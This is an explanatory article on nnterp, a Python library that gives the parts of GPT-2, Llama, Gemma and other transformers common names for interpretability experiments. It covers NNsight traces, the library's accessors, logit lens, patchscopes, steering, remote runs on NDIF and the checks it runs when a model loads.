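# nnterp: one interface for looking inside many transformer models

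## The problem nnterp addresses

nnterp is an open-source Python library for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it. The library gives researchers one set of names for the internal parts of many transformer language models, so that code written to study GPT-2 can also run on Llama or Gemma. Its author is Clément Dumas, a researcher at École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay and in the AI safety programme MATS. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, presents it as a thin layer on top of NNsight, an existing library for reading and editing what happens inside any model written in PyTorch, the standard Python framework for neural networks.

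A lot of work in this field relies on two operations. The first is reading an activation, a tensor of numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a text. The second is an intervention, which means changing an activation during a run and observing the effect on the output. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NNsight, describes an example in which Llama 3.1 8B receives the prompt "The truth is the" and three neurons in layer 16 are set to 10 at the last token. The model then inverts the meaning of its continuation, producing "lie", for instance, where it would have produced "truth".

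A result like that concerns one model. To find out whether it generalizes, the researcher has to run the same kind of experiment on other models, and usually has to rewrite the code first.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in that model, numbered 0 to 11), all built alike. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. Neither of them replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, which in GPT-2 and Llama looks like this:

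```
x = x + attention(norm(x))
x = x + mlp(norm(x))
```

Here `x` stands for the vectors of all the tokens, and `norm` rescales each vector to a standard size. Researchers call `x` the residual stream because every layer reads it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vectors once more, and the output head converts each one into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher score is more likely to come next.

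GPT-2 and Llama share all of these parts. What differs is what programmers called them. Most developers of open-weight models release them with code in the transformers library of the company Hugging Face, and in that library each architecture has its own file and its own habits. A module, in PyTorch, is a named part of a model, and these are the module names for two popular families:

| Part | GPT-2 | Llama |
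|---|---|---|
| Embedding | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` |
| List of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` |
| Attention, within a layer | `attn` | `self_attn` |
| MLP, within a layer | `mlp` | `mlp` |
| Final normalization | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` |
| Output head | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

In GPT-2, `transformer.h[5]` refers to layer 5. The same code raises an error on Llama, because the Llama object has no attribute called `transformer`. Meta's older OPT models use yet another path, `model.decoder.layers`.

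For one script and one new model, this takes a few minutes to fix. It becomes a bigger problem with ten models, or when one laboratory wants to run another's code on a model it wasn't written for. Dumas says researchers must choose between accepting a single tool's limitations and maintaining parallel codebases for different architectures. A wrong module name raises an error, so it doesn't lead anyone to publish a wrong number. But a change in what a module returns can go unnoticed if its name stays the same, as happened with some modules in version 4.54 of the transformers library.

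### Two ways of reaching the activations

Before specialized libraries existed, researchers mostly used PyTorch's hooks. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to a module and that PyTorch calls whenever the module runs. Hooks work on any module, but each point of access needs its own function, and the researcher has to remember to remove it afterwards. Two kinds of library emerged to replace this manual work.

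TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published in 2022, began by rewriting the models. Its original class, HookedTransformer, reimplements each architecture in the library's own code and loads the published weights into it. The advantage is easy to see for anyone starting out. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* loads GPT-2 with a single call, and another call returns a dictionary of nearly every activation in the model. The keys of that dictionary are the same for every architecture, so a researcher who has learned them on GPT-2 already knows them for Llama. The price is that someone has to write an adaptation for each new architecture, and the rewritten model may differ slightly in its numbers from the one its developers released. (Version 3.0 of TransformerLens, from April 2026, added a class that wraps the Hugging Face implementation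 instead.)

NNsight wraps every module of the Hugging Face implementation and exposes its inputs and outputs without changing the model, so researchers study the same code that everyone else runs. It works with any PyTorch network, including custom ones, so new architectures don't need to be rewritten. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in Llama in six lines of code with hooks and in three lines with NNsight. For very large models, researchers can add `remote=True` to a script to run the experiment on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps such models loaded for many users at once.

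Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues support the case for such tools with a survey of 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%, although much better open models were available. The researchers suggest that engineering and infrastructure are part of the reason. That seems plausible, but the survey can't separate the effect of awkward software from the effect of expensive graphics cards, which is probably larger.

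By default, NNsight leaves the Hugging Face module tree and its names unchanged. The maintainers of circuit-tracer, a tool for tracing which internal features of a model contributed to an output, ran into this problem when they added NNsight support. They had built the tool on TransformerLens and wanted it to also work on models nobody had ported. According to the *v0.3.0* release notes, a completely new model still takes extra work because the user must specify where its relevant parts are.

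### An NNsight trace, step by step

nnterp users write NNsight code, so it helps to see how a piece of it runs. This example reads one activation in GPT-2 and changes another:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

prompt = "The capital of Italy is"

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(prompt):
    early = model.transformer.h[2].output.save()
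    model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1] = 0
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The line that creates `model` fetches GPT-2 from Hugging Face, and `dispatch=True` loads its weights into memory right away.

The `with` line opens a trace, a block of code that runs during the model's forward pass. The forward pass turns a prompt into logits by running it once through the model, from embedding to output head. Python would normally execute the indented lines immediately. NNsight instead extracts them, starts the model on the prompt, and runs them in a separate thread alongside the model.

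In that thread, the first indented line needs the output of layer 2, so the thread pauses until the model has computed that layer. It then receives the actual tensor, which is the residual stream after layer 2. The tensor's shape is 1 × 5 × 768, for one prompt, five tokens and 768 numbers per token.

The next line intervenes by overwriting the vector at the last token, "is", with zeros, and layer 6 then computes with the altered tensor. (Assigning to `.output` without the brackets would replace the whole tensor with a new one.) Because the last position enters layer 6 as zeros, any information about Italy in the final prediction must have come through attention to the four earlier tokens from that layer onwards. Comparing these logits with those from an unmodified run shows how much the prediction depended on what layers 0 to 5 had gathered at that position.

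`.save()` marks a value to keep. NNsight discards everything else when the block ends, which saves memory because a large model produces far more activations than anyone wants to store. After the block, `early` and `logits` are ordinary tensors.

The lines must follow the order in which the model computes the tensors. The forward pass runs once, from the first layer to the last, and NNsight provides each tensor as the model produces it. If the line for layer 2 came after the line for layer 5, the thread would wait for a layer that had already run, and the trace would fail. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, a guide for nnterp users, shows this with two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 and applies the same rule within a layer: attention first, then the MLP, then the layer's output. The order also matters for gradients. A script that needs the gradient at layer 1 has to fetch that layer's output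 before the logits, then use the stored tensor in the backward pass.

When an experiment needs only the early layers, calling `tracer.stop()` ends the forward pass after them. According to NDIF, this often lets such experiments run at two to five times the speed on large models.

The 2024 paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describes an earlier design, in which the block first builds a graph of the planned operations and nothing runs until the block closes. Since version 0.5, the code in the block has worked on real tensors as they arrive, so an ordinary Python `if` can branch on an activation's value.

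A second mismatch, in what modules return, can cause errors. Older guides use `.output[0]` for layer 2 because GPT-2's layers used to return a tuple whose first item was the tensor. According to the README for *nnsight* 0.8.4 (November 2026) on PyPI, a GPT-2 layer now returns a plain tensor, while attention blocks still return a tuple. On a plain tensor, `[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch without raising an error, so a script meant to edit several prompts at once would change only that one.

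Moving the example to Llama means replacing `model.transformer.h` with `model.model.layers` on every line. (The first `model` is the Python variable, and the second is Hugging Face's name for the module.) The nnsight README uses `model.transformer.h` in its GPT-2 examples and `model.model.layers` in its Llama example.

### Dumas's position

Dumas describes a trade-off that the field had come to accept. TransformerLens offered uniform names but required rewriting the models, while NNsight kept the original models and their inconsistent names. The paper concludes that this trade-off "is not fundamental". Hugging Face's code can still run the models while a thin layer on top gives the modules common names, so that `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the same place in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma.

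The argument looks sound for names, since giving a module a second name doesn't change its computation and the original names stay available. But researchers also want uniform access to things that have no module of their own in the Hugging Face code, which renaming can't provide. In the README for version 1.3.0, Dumas still lists access to queries, keys and values, the intermediate vectors used in attention, as a feature to add.

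According to the front page of nnterp's documentation, users need to know NNsight first and will have to use it directly for anything complex. The page also states that some Hugging Face models won't load.

### Releases, maintenance and use

Dumas created the repository on 8 August 2024. In March 2025 it was still a "small package" of helper functions around NNsight, according to Ecosyste.ms' *nnterp* (2024), an entry in an index of open-source projects. It had 9 stars on GitHub, where users star a project to bookmark or endorse it. The functions loaded a model, collected activations from chosen layers and ran a few common analyses. One file was meant to let users work with TransformerLens and Hugging Face models in a similar way, so a common interface was an early goal.

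By version 1.0.0, the library had its present design, built around the class StandardizedTransformer, which represents a loaded model whose modules have the same names in every architecture. The project depends closely on Hugging Face. According to the README on PyPI's *nnterp* page for that release, Dumas restricted it to the 4.53 series of the transformers library, the only one tested at that point.

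Dumas posted the seven-page paper on arXiv on 18 November 2025 and revised it on 14 December. It was accepted by the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The repository has since moved from Dumas's personal account to ndif-team, the GitHub organization that also hosts NNsight. This is a good sign for maintenance, because changes to NNsight could break nnterp and the same organization now hosts both. On 12 January 2026, Ecosyste.ms listed 72 stars, 6 forks (copies made by other users to work on) and 11 open issues. It lists the licence as MIT, which permits nearly any use.

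Version 1.3.0 of nnterp is on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages. Unlike the README for 1.2.2, its README describes how to steer single tokens or single prompts in a batch, where steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream. It still refers to `LanguageModel`, the NNsight class that StandardizedTransformer extends, but NNsight's own quick start now uses `TransformersModel`. The two current releases may still be compatible, but a small test is worthwhile for anyone installing both.

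It is hard to tell how many people use nnterp. Its repository went from 9 to 72 stars in ten months, but stars measure interest more than use. As of early December 2026, arXiv searches find only Dumas's own paper naming the library. This is weak evidence of disuse, because researchers tend to mention such tools in a methods section or only in their code's import lines, which searches of titles and abstracts don't cover.

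## How nnterp makes one script fit many models

With nnterp's StandardizedTransformer, the trace shown earlier for GPT-2 looks like this:

```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")

with model.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
    early = model.layers_output[2].save()
    model.layers_output[5][:, -1] = 0
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

To run the same experiment on Llama 2, a researcher changes `"gpt2"` to `"meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf"` and leaves the other lines alone.

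### Renaming the modules

NNsight accepts a `rename` argument, a dictionary that pairs original names with new ones, and nnterp supplies that dictionary. For GPT-2, Dumas lists five entries:

| Original name | New name | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| `transformer` | `model` | Container that holds the layers |
| `h` | `layers` | List of layers |
| `model.layers` | `layers` | The same list, moved to the top level |
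| `attn` | `self_attn` | Attention block within a layer |
| `transformer.ln_f` | `ln_final` | Final normalization |

A plain name applies wherever it occurs, so `attn` becomes `self_attn` in all 12 layers. A name with a dot is a path from the top of the model, and these entries lift a nested module to the top level. That is why `model.layers` works both for GPT-2, which keeps its layers in a container called `transformer`, and for Llama, which keeps them in one called `model`. GPT-2's `mlp` and `lm_head` already have the standard names. Every model ends up with this tree:

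```
StandardizedTransformer
├── embed_tokens
├── layers
│   ├── self_attn
│   └── mlp
├── ln_final
└── lm_head
```

The scheme is close to Llama's own, except that Llama's `norm` becomes `ln_final`.

The new names are only extra labels on NNsight's wrappers, so `model.transformer.h` still works for GPT-2. According to nnterp's documentation page *Model Validation & Testing*, the renaming might still change behavior in some edge cases. The page gives no example, but one plausible case is a custom model that already uses the name `layers` for something else.

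Configuration keys, like module names, differ between models. The width of the residual stream is `n_embd` in GPT-2's configuration, `hidden_size` in Llama's and `d_model` in some others. According to its *Documentation*, nnterp tries all three keys by default. It makes the width available as `model.hidden_size`, alongside `num_layers`, `num_heads` and `vocab_size`.

### Tensors and tuples

Even with common module names, `model.layers[5].output` can be a tensor or a tuple, depending on the architecture and the transformers release. The return type changed for Llama and Qwen layers in transformers 4.54, for example. Dumas therefore recommends accessors, which are properties that read or set the tensor in the same form for every model. When nnterp loads a model, it detects which modules return tuples and unwraps them from then on.

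| Accessor | What it reads or sets |
|---|---|
| `token_embeddings` | Output of the embedding |
| `layers_input[i]`, `layers_output[i]` | Residual stream before and after layer i |
| `attentions_input[i]`, `attentions_output[i]` | Input and output of layer i's attention block |
| `mlps_input[i]`, `mlps_output[i]` | Input and output of layer i's MLP |

All of these tensors have the shape prompts × tokens × width, which is 1 × 5 × 768 in the example above, except that the last dimension of `model.logits` has one score per vocabulary entry. `model.next_token_probs` gives the probabilities at the last position only, and it assumes left padding. The tokenizer pads the shorter prompts in a batch, and the last position is a real token in every prompt only if the padding is on the left.

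Researchers can also assign to an accessor. The README for version 1.3.0 by Dumas includes an example that adds the output of layer 3 to that of layer 10:

```python
with model.trace("Hello world"):
    layer_3 = model.layers_output[3]
    model.layers_output[10] = model.layers_output[10] + layer_3
```

NNsight's rule about order still applies, so the line for layer 3 has to come first. Writing the sum as `model.layers_output[10] + model.layers_output[3]` would fail, because Python evaluates the left side first and the trace would try to read layer 3 after it had already run.

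The accessors guarantee the same form across models, but the same name can still refer to different quantities. In Llama, `token_embeddings` and `layers_input[0]` hold the same numbers, whereas in GPT-2 they differ because the model adds a vector for each token's position in between. In GPT-2 and Llama, `attentions_output[5]` is what the layer adds to the residual stream, but Gemma 2 normalizes the attention block's output before adding it. A script that measures how much each attention block contributes will therefore run on all three models and measure something slightly different on Gemma 2. Renaming and unwrapping can't remove these differences because they are part of the architectures.

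### Architectures with unknown names

If nnterp can't find a part of the model, loading stops with an error such as "Could not find layers module". The user then describes the model in a `RenameConfig`. The paper's example is an invented architecture in which every part has an unusual name:

```python
from nnterp.rename_utils import RenameConfig
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

config = RenameConfig(
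    layers_name="custom_layers",
    model_name="custom_transformer",
    mlp_name="custom_ffn",
    attn_name="custom_attention",
    lm_head_name="custom_head",
    ln_final_name="custom_norm",
)

model = StandardizedTransformer("your-model-name", rename_config=config)
```

Each field corresponds to a module's role, and its value is the name the model's developers gave that module. This configuration makes `custom_layers` available as `layers`, and the attention module inside each layer available as `self_attn`. `layers_output[5]` and the built-in methods then work as they do for GPT-2.

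Only the parts that nnterp fails to find need an entry. According to nnterp's *Adding Support for Your Model*, an entry can also be a dotted path to a nested module, such as `"custom_transformer.encoder_layers"`, or a list of candidate names, such as `["ffn", "feed_forward", "mlp_block"]`. A list helps when module names vary within a family of models.

Some architectures lack one of the standard parts. OPT, for example, has no single MLP module, because Hugging Face's code puts the MLP's two matrices directly into the layer. For such models, setting `ignore_mlp=True` makes nnterp skip the MLP. `mlps_output` is then unavailable, but a script that uses only layer outputs still runs.

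### The same names without StandardizedTransformer

Some researchers will want the naming scheme but not the class, for instance because their code already builds on NNsight. The function `get_rename_dict()` returns nnterp's renaming rules as a dictionary. It takes no model name, so one dictionary serves every architecture that the library knows:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel
from nnterp import get_rename_dict

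model = LanguageModel("gpt2", rename=get_rename_dict())
```

`model.layers` now works, but the accessors are missing, so the researcher has to deal with tuples again.

`ModuleAccessor` goes one step further and does without traces. It takes a Hugging Face model and returns ordinary PyTorch modules under the standard names. According to nnterp's *Advanced Features*, this suits users who want to attach hooks or look at weights:

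```python
from nnterp import ModuleAccessor
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

hf_model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2")
mlp_5 = ModuleAccessor(hf_model).get_mlp(5)
```

nnterp standardizes names only down to this level. Inside the MLP, GPT-2 has two matrices called `c_fc` and `c_proj`, while Llama has three called `gate_proj`, `up_proj` and `down_proj`. GPT-2 also stores its matrices transposed relative to Llama's. Code that compares weights across models still needs a separate case for each family.

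### The logit lens

nnterp ships with several common methods, all written against the standard names. The simplest is the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applied the model's usual last step, the final normalization and the output head, to the intermediate layers of GPT-2 and found that the resulting predictions made intuitive sense. For layer `l`:

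```
p_l = softmax(W_U · LN_final(h_l))
```

Here `h_l` is one token's vector in the residual stream after layer `l`, `LN_final` is the final normalization, and `W_U` is the output head's matrix. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

`logit_lens(model, prompts)` computes this at every layer for the last token of each prompt. The result has the shape prompts × layers × vocabulary, or 1 × 12 × 50,257 for one prompt in the smallest GPT-2. To decode another token or activation, a researcher can call `model.project_on_vocab(...)` inside a trace. The NNsight README on PyPI gives the plain NNsight equivalent for GPT-2 as `model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(hidden))`. Llama uses a different name for the normalization.

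In GPT-2 and Llama, the last row reproduces the model's prediction, which is an easy sanity check. The check may fail on Gemma 2. According to nnterp's *Basic Usage*, `project_on_vocab` applies `ln_final` and `lm_head`, but Gemma 2 also compresses its logits after the output head. Omitting that step changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the tokens.

The early rows need more caution, because nothing in training requires a middle layer to produce vectors that the output head can read, and models differ in how soon their layers do. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, for example, the lens can produce mostly unreadable tokens for the first 20 of 32 layers. So if "Paris" shows up at a later layer in one model than in another, running the same script on both can't show whether the first model retrieved the answer later or only converted it later into a form that the lens can decode.

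### Patchscopes

A patchscope reads a vector by giving it back to the model in a different context. Google PAIR, the company's research group on people and AI, describes the method as cutting out and replacing internal vectors between different prompts and layers. nnterp's `patchscope_lens` carries it out as follows:

1. It runs a source prompt, such as "The capital of England is", and keeps the last token's vector after layer `l`.
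2. It runs a target prompt and overwrites the vector of one chosen token after layer `l` with the stored one.
3. The remaining layers compute with the replacement, and the function records the probabilities of the next token.

```
h_l[target, i] ← h_l[source, last]
```

By default nnterp repeats this for every layer, once per layer, and returns a tensor of shape prompts × layers × vocabulary.

What the method reveals depends on the target prompt. The helper `repeat_prompt()` builds one used in the original patchscopes paper. Its first lines are "king king", "1135 1135" and "hello hello", and its last line is "?", the token to overwrite. A model that has learned to continue repetition patterns should output the word that the inserted vector represents. Unlike the logit lens, this method doesn't assume that the output head can decode the vector directly. But the result depends on how well the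 model handles the target prompt, which varies between models.

```python
from nnterp.interventions import patchscope_lens, repeat_prompt

probs = patchscope_lens(
    model,
    source_prompts=["The capital of England is"],
    target_patch_prompts=repeat_prompt(),
    layers=10,
)
```

The README for version 1.3.0 passes `layer_to_patch=10` here. The function's current signature has no such argument, so users should write `layers`. They can also supply stored vectors through `latents` instead of source prompts, in a tensor of shape layers × prompts × width. `get_token_activations` collects vectors in exactly this layout. (The order of the first two dimensions is the reverse of what `logit_lens` returns, which is easy to get wrong when the number of prompts happens to equal the number of layers.)

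### Steering

For steering, nnterp scales the chosen vector `v` by a factor `α` and adds it after layer `l`, which pushes the model's output in some direction:

```
h_l ← h_l + α · v
```

```python
with model.trace("The weather today is"):
    model.steer(layers=[5, 10], steering_vector=v, factor=1.5)
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

If two layers are listed, nnterp adds the vector at both, by default at every token of every prompt. `token_positions` limits the change to certain tokens, and `batch_index` to certain prompts in the batch. In a batch with left padding, position 0 of a shorter prompt is a padding token, so it is safer to count from the end, with -1 for the last token.

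The documentation's examples use random vectors, which show the syntax but have no meaning. Dumas mentions in an older README that a useful vector can come from differences in activations between concepts. For example, a researcher might use `get_token_activations` to collect vectors for happy and sad sentences, then subtract one average from the other.

The experimenter has to do this calculation separately for each model. A vector from GPT-2 has 768 numbers and one from Llama 2 7B has 4,096, and even when two models have the same width, their directions don't share a meaning. A factor of 1.5 isn't comparable across models either, because the typical length of their residual-stream vectors varies a lot. The steering code stays the same, but the experimenter has to choose the strength for each model.

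### Tracking particular answers

A full distribution over 50,257 tokens is hard to read, and most experiments concern only a few possible answers. The `Prompt` class stores a prompt together with categories of target words, and `run_prompts` returns one probability per category.

Tokenizers complicate this, because " Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are usually different tokens, and a longer word may take several. nnterp takes the first token of each target word, with and without a leading space, and adds up the probabilities:

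```
P(category) = sum of p(t) over all t in T
```

`T` is the set of these first tokens. For the category `["London", "Madrid"]`, it might contain " London", "Lon", " Mad" and "Ma", depending on the tokenizer.

The sum can therefore include unintended words. " Mad" could also begin "Madison", and if the target is the phrase "the country of France", the method tracks only "the", which gives very little information about the rest. `has_no_collisions()` checks whether two categories share a token, but it can't detect an unrelated word with the same beginning. This matters when comparing models, because if one tokenizer keeps "Madrid" whole and another splits it, the second model's score covers more words than the first's. Dumas's examples print the tracked tokens for each category, which is a good habit with every new tokenizer.

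### One script on GPT-2 and Llama

The following script asks how the probability of "Paris" develops from layer to layer:

```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer
from nnterp.interventions import logit_lens
from nnterp.prompt_utils import Prompt, run_prompts

model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")

answers = {"target": "Paris", "other": ["London", "Madrid"]}
prompt = Prompt.from_strings("The capital of France is", answers, model.tokenizer)

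results = run_prompts(model, [prompt], get_probs_func=logit_lens)
print(results["target"])
```

`run_prompts` normally uses only the model's final prediction. Passing `logit_lens` as `get_probs_func` makes it use the prediction at each layer instead, so `results["target"]` and `results["other"]` each contain 12 probabilities for the one prompt.

For Llama, only the line that loads the model changes:

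```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf")
```

The script now returns 32 probabilities per category, because this model has 32 layers. Layer 11 is the last in GPT-2 but about a third of the way through Llama, so a plot of both should use relative depth on its horizontal axis.

The documentation doesn't report measured results for this experiment. For the final prediction on the same prompt, the README shows 0.85 for "Paris" and 0.12 for the other two cities, while the paper shows 0.7 for "Paris" and 0.1 for London and Lyon. These numbers appear in code comments and only illustrate the output format.

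### Running on NDIF

For models too large for a researcher's own machine, nnterp can now use NDIF, the shared service for NNsight experiments. In the paper, Dumas still listed remote execution as something to explore. The current class has an argument for it:

```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", remote=True)
probs = logit_lens(model, "The capital of France is", remote=True)
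```

With `remote=True` in the first line, nnterp doesn't load the weights locally. It also prepares its own code to be sent to NDIF, because the servers there need that code to interpret names like `layers_output`. In the second line, `remote=True` sends the computation to NDIF. The user needs an NDIF key, and the chosen model must be available on the service. NDIF's status page shows whether it is.

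### What is still missing

In the 1.3.0 README, Dumas ranks the missing features by usefulness and puts helpers for gradients first. Researchers can already compute gradients by calling NNsight's `backward()` inside a trace, so the helpers would be a shortcut. Support for vLLM, a fast engine for running language models, comes second, to be added "when NNsight supports it". NNsight's README now describes a vLLM wrapper, so that condition is now met. A third item concerns NNsight's cache, which records many activations at once but returns them as raw tuples for models that use tuples.

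Queries, keys and values come last in Dumas's ranking, although they matter a great deal for work on attention. GPT-2 computes all three with one matrix, called `c_attn`, and then splits the result into three parts of 768 numbers each. Llama uses separate modules called `q_proj`, `k_proj` and `v_proj`. An accessor for GPT-2 would have to read the right third of the tensor and, when setting a value, write to that same third. Until someone adds one, researchers need separate code for each architecture, such as `model.layers[5].self_attn.q_proj.output` for Llama and a slice of the output of `c_attn` for GPT-2. The paper also names the intermediate activations of the MLP and the router logits of mixture-of-experts models, which are the scores that determine which subnetworks process a token.

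## What the validation tests check and what they miss

In July 2025, a new release of Hugging Face's transformers library changed what Llama and Qwen layers return. Some interpretability scripts then gave wrong results without raising an error. nnterp tests each model when it loads, mainly to prevent silent failures like this one.

Up to version 4.53, these layers returned a tuple, a fixed sequence of Python objects, whose first item was the residual stream. From 4.54 they returned the tensor itself. As with GPT-2's layers, the customary `output[0]` then selected only the first prompt. For two prompts of ten tokens, in a small model with a width of 768, the shapes are:

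| Expression | Up to 4.53 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | (2, 10, 768), both prompts | (10, 768), the first prompt only |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | (2, 768), the last token of each prompt | (10), the last number of each token's vector in the first prompt |

A script that sets `output[0][:]` to zero used to edit both prompts and now edits only one. A script that sets `output[0][:, -1]` to zero used to overwrite 1,536 numbers and now overwrites 10, so a researcher might conclude that the layer hardly matters. Testing the first script on a single prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would edit the same numbers as before.

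Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many experiments but doesn't name any in the paper. Version 4.54.0 came out on 25 July 2025 (overctrl, *release notes*, 2025). Hugging Face listed six breaking changes in *pypi transformers 4.54.0* (2025), none of which concerns the return type of layers. It also mentioned moving the handling of optional outputs, such as attention weights, out of the models' forward code. This is probably why the tuple disappeared, since its other items had carried those outputs.

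The opposite mistake is easier to notice. An example in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library used a custom Llama layer that still returned a tuple. Hugging Face's code tried to use the tuple as a tensor and stopped with an error, which sbhavani (2026), in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, then corrected. (That fix dates the change to 4.57, the series used for testing it.)

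According to Dumas, nnterp's load-time tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day. The paper doesn't specify which test failed, but if nnterp was still taking the first item, a shape check would have been enough, because the result would have had two dimensions instead of three. The tests protect only nnterp's accessors, so a researcher who writes `model.layers[5].output[0]` in an nnterp script can still make the original mistake.

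### The checks at loading

Dumas's paper and NDIF's *Model Validation & Testing*, a page of the nnterp documentation, together describe five checks:

| Check | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Names | nnterp finds the expected modules under their standard names |
| Shapes | Layer outputs have the shape prompts × tokens × width |
| Attention probabilities, if enabled | They have the right shape, sum to 1 for each token, and affect the output when changed |
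| Interventions | Changing an activation changes the model's output |
| Layer skipping | Skipping layers "preserves causality", in the paper's terms |

The documentation page leaves out the last two, so it isn't certain that the current version runs them at every load.

The intervention check is weak by itself. If an edit reached only the first of two prompts, as in the 4.54 case, the output would still change and the check would pass. Checking the shape would reveal that error.

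Layer skipping is a stricter test because it predicts exact numbers. An example in nnterp's documentation shows the idea, here in a shorter form with two traces instead of three:

```python
import torch

prompt = "The capital of Italy is"

with model.trace(prompt):
    h_6 = model.layers_output[6].save()
    normal = model.logits.save()

with model.trace(prompt):
    model.skip_layers(0, 6, skip_with=h_6)
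    skipped = model.logits.save()

assert torch.allclose(normal, skipped)
```

The first trace is an ordinary run that stores the residual stream after layer 6 and the final logits. In the second, layers 0 to 6 don't run, and layer 7 receives the stored tensor. In GPT-2, layers 7 to 11 learn about the earlier layers only through the residual stream, so they do the same calculation in both runs:

```
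logits = head(layers 7 to 11 (h_6))
```

The logits should therefore agree up to rounding. They would differ if `layers_output[6]` actually returned the output of layer 5, because the second run would then lack layer 6's contribution. If nnterp passed on a tensor where the model expected a tuple, the run would fail or produce different logits. (The documentation's own snippet stores the logits of the skipped run as `result` but compares `results_skipped`, so it stops with a `NameError` when copied as it stands.)

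Researchers can also skip layers as an experiment. Without `skip_with`, the method passes the first skipped layer's input straight through, which removes the skipped layers' contribution.

### Testing a model without its weights

Some of these checks need tensor values, while others need only shapes. For the latter, NNsight provides `model.scan()`, which runs the model's code without the weights and produces the shape of each tensor but no values. `model.trace()` loads the weights and computes everything. When nnterp checks the names, it tries `scan()` first and falls back on `trace()` if that fails.

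A scan can show that layer 5 returns a tensor of shape 1 × 5 × 768, but not that attention probabilities sum to 1 or that changing them affects the logits.

By default, nnterp loads the weights onto the available devices. Setting `allow_dispatch=False` prevents this, which is convenient for a large model, but nnterp then skips some tests. It chooses this setting automatically when `remote=True`, the option for running experiments on NDIF. The largest models, which most researchers can only run remotely, therefore get the fewest checks.

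Users can also limit the attention check to shapes with `check_attn_probs_with_trace=False`, or turn off name validation with `check_renaming=False`. Without name validation, nnterp may not have detected whether layers return tuples, so the user has to call `model.detect_layer_output_type()` or pass that information to `skip_layers` directly.

### Running the tests by hand

The test suite comes with the package, and researchers can run it on particular models:

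```
python -m nnterp run_tests --model-names "gpt2"
```

For a quicker test, they can name a model class from the transformers library:

```
python -m nnterp run_tests --class-names "LlamaForCausalLM"
```

This command uses toy models, which have the same code as the full-sized ones but far fewer parameters. Toy models are well suited to finding a renamed module or a changed return type. They may miss a problem that depends on a particular model's settings, since two models of the same class can run different branches of the code.

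nnterp also compares the installed versions of NNsight and transformers with the versions on which the tests have run. If the pair is new, it prints a warning and suggests a manual run. The model still loads. According to NDIF, an architecture without official testing is "probably working correctly" if it loads, which seems fair for names and shapes and too optimistic for attention probabilities.

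### Attention probabilities

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 of them in the smallest GPT-2. For each token, every head distributes its attention over that token and the earlier ones. These weights are the attention probabilities, `A` in the usual formula:

```
A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d + mask)
output = A·V
```

`Q`, `K` and `V` are the queries, keys and values, `d` is the length of a query, and the mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. For one prompt of five tokens in GPT-2, a layer's attention probabilities form a tensor of shape 1 × 12 × 5 × 5, and each row of five sums to 1.

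Researchers often want to see these weights or change them, for example to find out which earlier word a head uses. But `A` is an intermediate variable inside the attention block's code, which renaming can't reach. The faster attention implementations don't expose it at all, because they combine the whole calculation into one optimized operation. nnterp therefore needs the slower "eager" implementation, which carries out the steps one by one:

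```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2", enable_attention_probs=True)

with model.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
    probs = model.attention_probabilities[5].save()
```

If the user also asks for a faster implementation, nnterp raises an error.

To reach the variable, nnterp uses an NNsight feature called `source`, which gives access to the individual function calls inside a module's forward code. Someone has to find the right call for each architecture. The worked example in nnterp's documentation is GPT-J, an open model from 2021. It loads normally, but the attention test fails with a warning. The solution is this path:

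```
attention_module.source.self__attn_0.source.self_attn_dropout_0
```

The path begins in the forward code of GPT-J's attention block and goes to the first call of `self._attn`, which calculates attention. Inside that function, the path ends at the output of the first call of `self.attn_dropout`. Dropout randomly zeroes some attention weights during training and does nothing afterwards, so its output here is the tensor the model multiplies by the values. The researcher puts the path in a small class and passes it to nnterp through `RenameConfig`.

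Every part of this path comes from Hugging Face's source code. If a developer renames `attn_dropout` to `dropout`, the model computes the same numbers, but the old path no longer exists and using it causes an error. Adding an earlier call to the same function would be worse, because the path would then lead to a different tensor without an error.

The load-time check catches many mistakes of this kind, since few other tensors in an attention block have this shape and rows that sum to 1. By default it examines only layer 0, and `model.attention_probabilities.check_source(layer=10)` repeats it on layer 10. NDIF also warns that a model might transform the probabilities again before using them. A hook placed before that step would pass all three parts of the check but return weights that differ from the ones the model uses. Calling `model.attention_probabilities.print_source()` displays the code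 around the hook, which is worth reading before publishing results about attention.

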